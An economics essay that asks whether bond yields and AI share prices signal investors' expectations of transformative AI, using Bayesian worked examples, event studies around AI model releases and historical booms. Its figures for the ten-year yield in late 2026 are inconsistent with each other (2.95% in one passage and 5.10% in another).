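Economic models disagree about how AI would affect interest rates, including two by the same economist. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), AI takes over work that people did for wages, and households that were wealthier when it arrived receive more of the income. Interest rates rise substantially beforehand. In Maresca's later model, summarised by Marginal Revolution, AI lowers the yields on safe bonds of every maturity, while the extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. British history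 looks more like the second model, since the return on industrial capital rose while consol yields stayed flat. But legal barriers in Britain separated investors in industry from investors in consols, and no such barriers exist now.

Investors who bought shares in railway, electric light and internet companies recognised an important technology long before it had its full effect, but expected too much profit too soon. If AI investors make the same mistake, transformative AI will arrive later than they expect. The record therefore does not support a general rule that markets are slow to notice new technology. Some forecasts have been too low, however, such as analysts' forecasts of Nvidia's sales in 2023, and the railway investors of the 1840s apparently saw only about two years ahead. If bond investors can see no further than that, yields might not move until shortly before growth does.

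### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much a lack of movement in interest rates should change someone's mind. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving within twenty years. If it is coming, there is a 50% chance that real rates would already have risen enough for anyone to notice. If it is not coming, there is a 20% chance that they would have risen anyway, for some other reason. The forecaster then sees no clear rise:

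(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.25 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 38%

The evidence lowers the probability by twelve percentage points, which is useful but far from conclusive. A clear rise in rates would have raised it to 71%.

The table keeps the false-alarm rate at 20% and varies the other two inputs.

| Chance that rates would signal a true arrival | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
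|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 50% | 14% | 38% | 71% |
| 80% | 6% | 20% | 50% |
| 95% | 2% | 6% | 20% |

In the first row, rates are as likely to rise without AI as with it, so flat rates are not evidence either way. In the last row, flat rates are close to decisive. The false-alarm rate matters less. In the original example, lowering it from 20% to 5% gives a result of 34%, and raising it to 40% gives 45%.

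Most disagreements about the argument are about the first column. For rates to signal a true arrival, investors must foresee it and their foresight must raise yields. If investors have a 70% chance of foreseeing it, and yields have a 70% chance of responding when they do, the chance of a signal is 49%, close to the figure in the example. A person who is sure that investors would foresee transformative AI, but thinks there is a 25% chance that yields would not respond, would use 75%. Flat rates would then lower a 50% chance of arrival to 24%, and it could fall further only if the person became more confident that yields would respond.

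The size of the expected change is a good reason to choose a higher figure than past accelerations would suggest, but the poor record of long-range forecasting is a reason not to go too high. Anything from about 30% to 80% seems defensible. A starting probability of 50% would fall to 47% at the low end of that range and to 20% at the high end, so reasonable people can disagree considerably about what the same yields imply.

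The starting probability must also leave out whatever the forecaster has already learned from markets. Someone who doubts short timelines because economists and investors doubt them would count much of this evidence twice by applying the rule.

### Bond yields around new AI models

If yields respond to AI as Chow and colleagues expect, good news about AI should raise them. But in the first version of their study, published in 2025, Andrews and Farboodi found that Treasury yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024.

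The 2026 version by Andrews and Farboodi covers 30 release dates up to December 2025 and finds similar declines, which lasted about six weeks. They were concentrated around 17 releases when forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for general AI earlier. The result holds up under many checks, but the windows extend up to six weeks on either side of each release, and 16 of the 30 dates fell in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. With so few separate periods, other news could have contributed to the declines.

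In the simplest model, the falls in bond yields mean investors expected less growth, or thought an extreme outcome less likely, after seeing better AI. Taken literally, each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, which adds up to about 1.5 points across all thirty releases. Andrews and Farboodi concede that this may seem surprisingly large, and consider other explanations. AI might enrich people who save most of what they gain, or it might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. The second explanation has less support, because the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases. Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500 also hardly moved, which is odd if investors learned something important from the releases.

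Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Their study is less helpful on timelines, since its results don't show whether falling yields mean slower growth or faster growth that benefits someone else. If good news about AI can lower yields, a low yield is weaker evidence that investors expect nothing to happen. This is a reason to use a lower probability in the worked example that rates would signal transformative AI if it were coming.

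### Yields in late 2026

Long-term real yields have nonetheless risen a good deal. The ten-year yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.95% in December 2026. *The Scott Bessent Trade* (Kotok, 2026) puts the thirty-year yield at about 2.95% on 24 September and says that a yield of 3% had not been available for 25 years. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that real yields, rather than expected inflation, account for most of the rise in nominal ten-year yields between February and September. Real yields also rose in other countries, as they should if investors expect AI to speed up growth everywhere. *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported in August that real borrowing costs in major economies were at their highest in more than a decade.

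Robertson connects the rise in interest rates with heavy bond sales by governments and AI companies. If AI companies are pushing up rates by borrowing to build data centres, at least somebody expects high returns from AI, but if governments are responsible, the rise has nothing to do with AI.

Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits for high long-term yields. He argues that if AI borrowing had been holding yields up, they should have dropped when AI shares fell sharply in early November, but they barely changed. He adds that companies' net borrowing was far below its level in the technology bubble of the early 2000s. But a single week is weak evidence, because something else may have pushed yields up at the same time. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) reports that investors were worried that month about Federal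 Reserve rate increases.

*AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) describes a day in October when the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points to 5.10% despite two worse-than-expected inflation reports. The fall could mean that investors had become less hopeful about growth from AI, but frightened investors also buy government bonds when shares fall for other reasons.

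Yields have fallen both when AI models improved and when AI shares slumped, and a simple reading of yields as a growth forecast can't explain both. Their rise of 1.35 points since 2022 is too small, and has too many possible causes, to be good evidence about timelines. The level of yields is more useful than the change. Under the model's assumptions, a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years would add about 4 points to the ten-year yield. If investors saw a 50% chance, the yield without AI would have to be about −1%, as it was for a time during the pandemic. That is hard to believe when inflation is 4% and investors expect higher interest rates. A 10% chance would add only about 0.7 points, which could easily be part of the present yield.

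### AI shares and earlier booms

Share prices clearly show that investors think AI matters, even though the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell about 9% in the autumn of 2026. It was near 29,500 in mid-September, around the time *30-Year TIPS Yield Nearly 3% Above Inflation* (Terzo, 2026) appeared, and near 26,900 in early December.

Even a valuation above a trillion dollars does not require transformative AI. Suppose an investor who bought Anthropic shares at its listing, when the company was valued at $1.3 trillion to $1.75 trillion, wants a return of 10% a year and expects the shares to sell for 25 times earnings in ten years. Assuming no dividends and no new shares, the company would then need to earn $135 billion to $180 billion a year. That would be among the largest profits any company has ever made, but less than 0.2% of today's world output. AI could support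 such a profit while adding very little to economic growth.

The price could also be high for reasons other than expected profit. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) describes investors who fear that AI will take away their income and pay extra for AI shares as insurance. The paper is unusual in that AI agents wrote all of it except the preface, and it offers a possible mechanism without measuring the size of the effect. The mechanism resembles the earlier finding that shares which do well when new firms displace old ones earn lower returns.

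Capital spending is another sign of what people expect. Andrews and Farboodi cite Wachter and Wachter, who use a model to infer from technology companies' spending and industry forecasts that expected growth is high but very uncertain. Railway and telecom companies also spent heavily based on their forecasts, and their spending was a poor guide to when the revenue would come.

The next table applies several earlier episodes to the prices of late 2026.

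| Episode | What happened | What it would suggest about AI now |
|---|---|---|
| British consols, 1820s to 1850s | Growth sped up by less than one point and yields stayed flat | Yields near 3% are compatible with a modest acceleration |
| American inflation-linked bonds, 1997–2004 | Real yields reached 4.3%, then halved before the productivity boom ended | A move of one or two points is a poor growth forecast |
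| British railways, 1840s | Investors forecast the network well and its profits badly | AI may spread as planned and still disappoint shareholders |
| Electric light, 1882 | Shares boomed forty years before most of the productivity gains | Investors may be right about AI and decades early |
| Nvidia, 2022 | Investors underestimated orders that were months away | Growth could also arrive sooner than prices imply |

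The first two rows, which concern bonds, suggest that yields are uninformative about anything short of a drastic change. The railway and electricity rows suggest that excitement about AI shares is a poor reason to expect transformative AI soon. The Nvidia row is weaker evidence than the others because it covers a single company.

AI may also spread faster than these technologies did, which makes the comparison less reliable. Railways and electric motors took decades to spread because people had to lay track and rebuild factories. If AI can do much of the work of developing and installing better AI, the delay could be far shorter. Data centres and power stations still take years to build, though, and past delays are no guide to how much faster the other steps could go.

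A crash in AI shares would be good evidence that investors had lowered their hopes for AI companies' profits, but only weak evidence that transformative AI was further away. Industries often crash after a boom, for many reasons, and people used the internet more every year while the Nasdaq collapsed.
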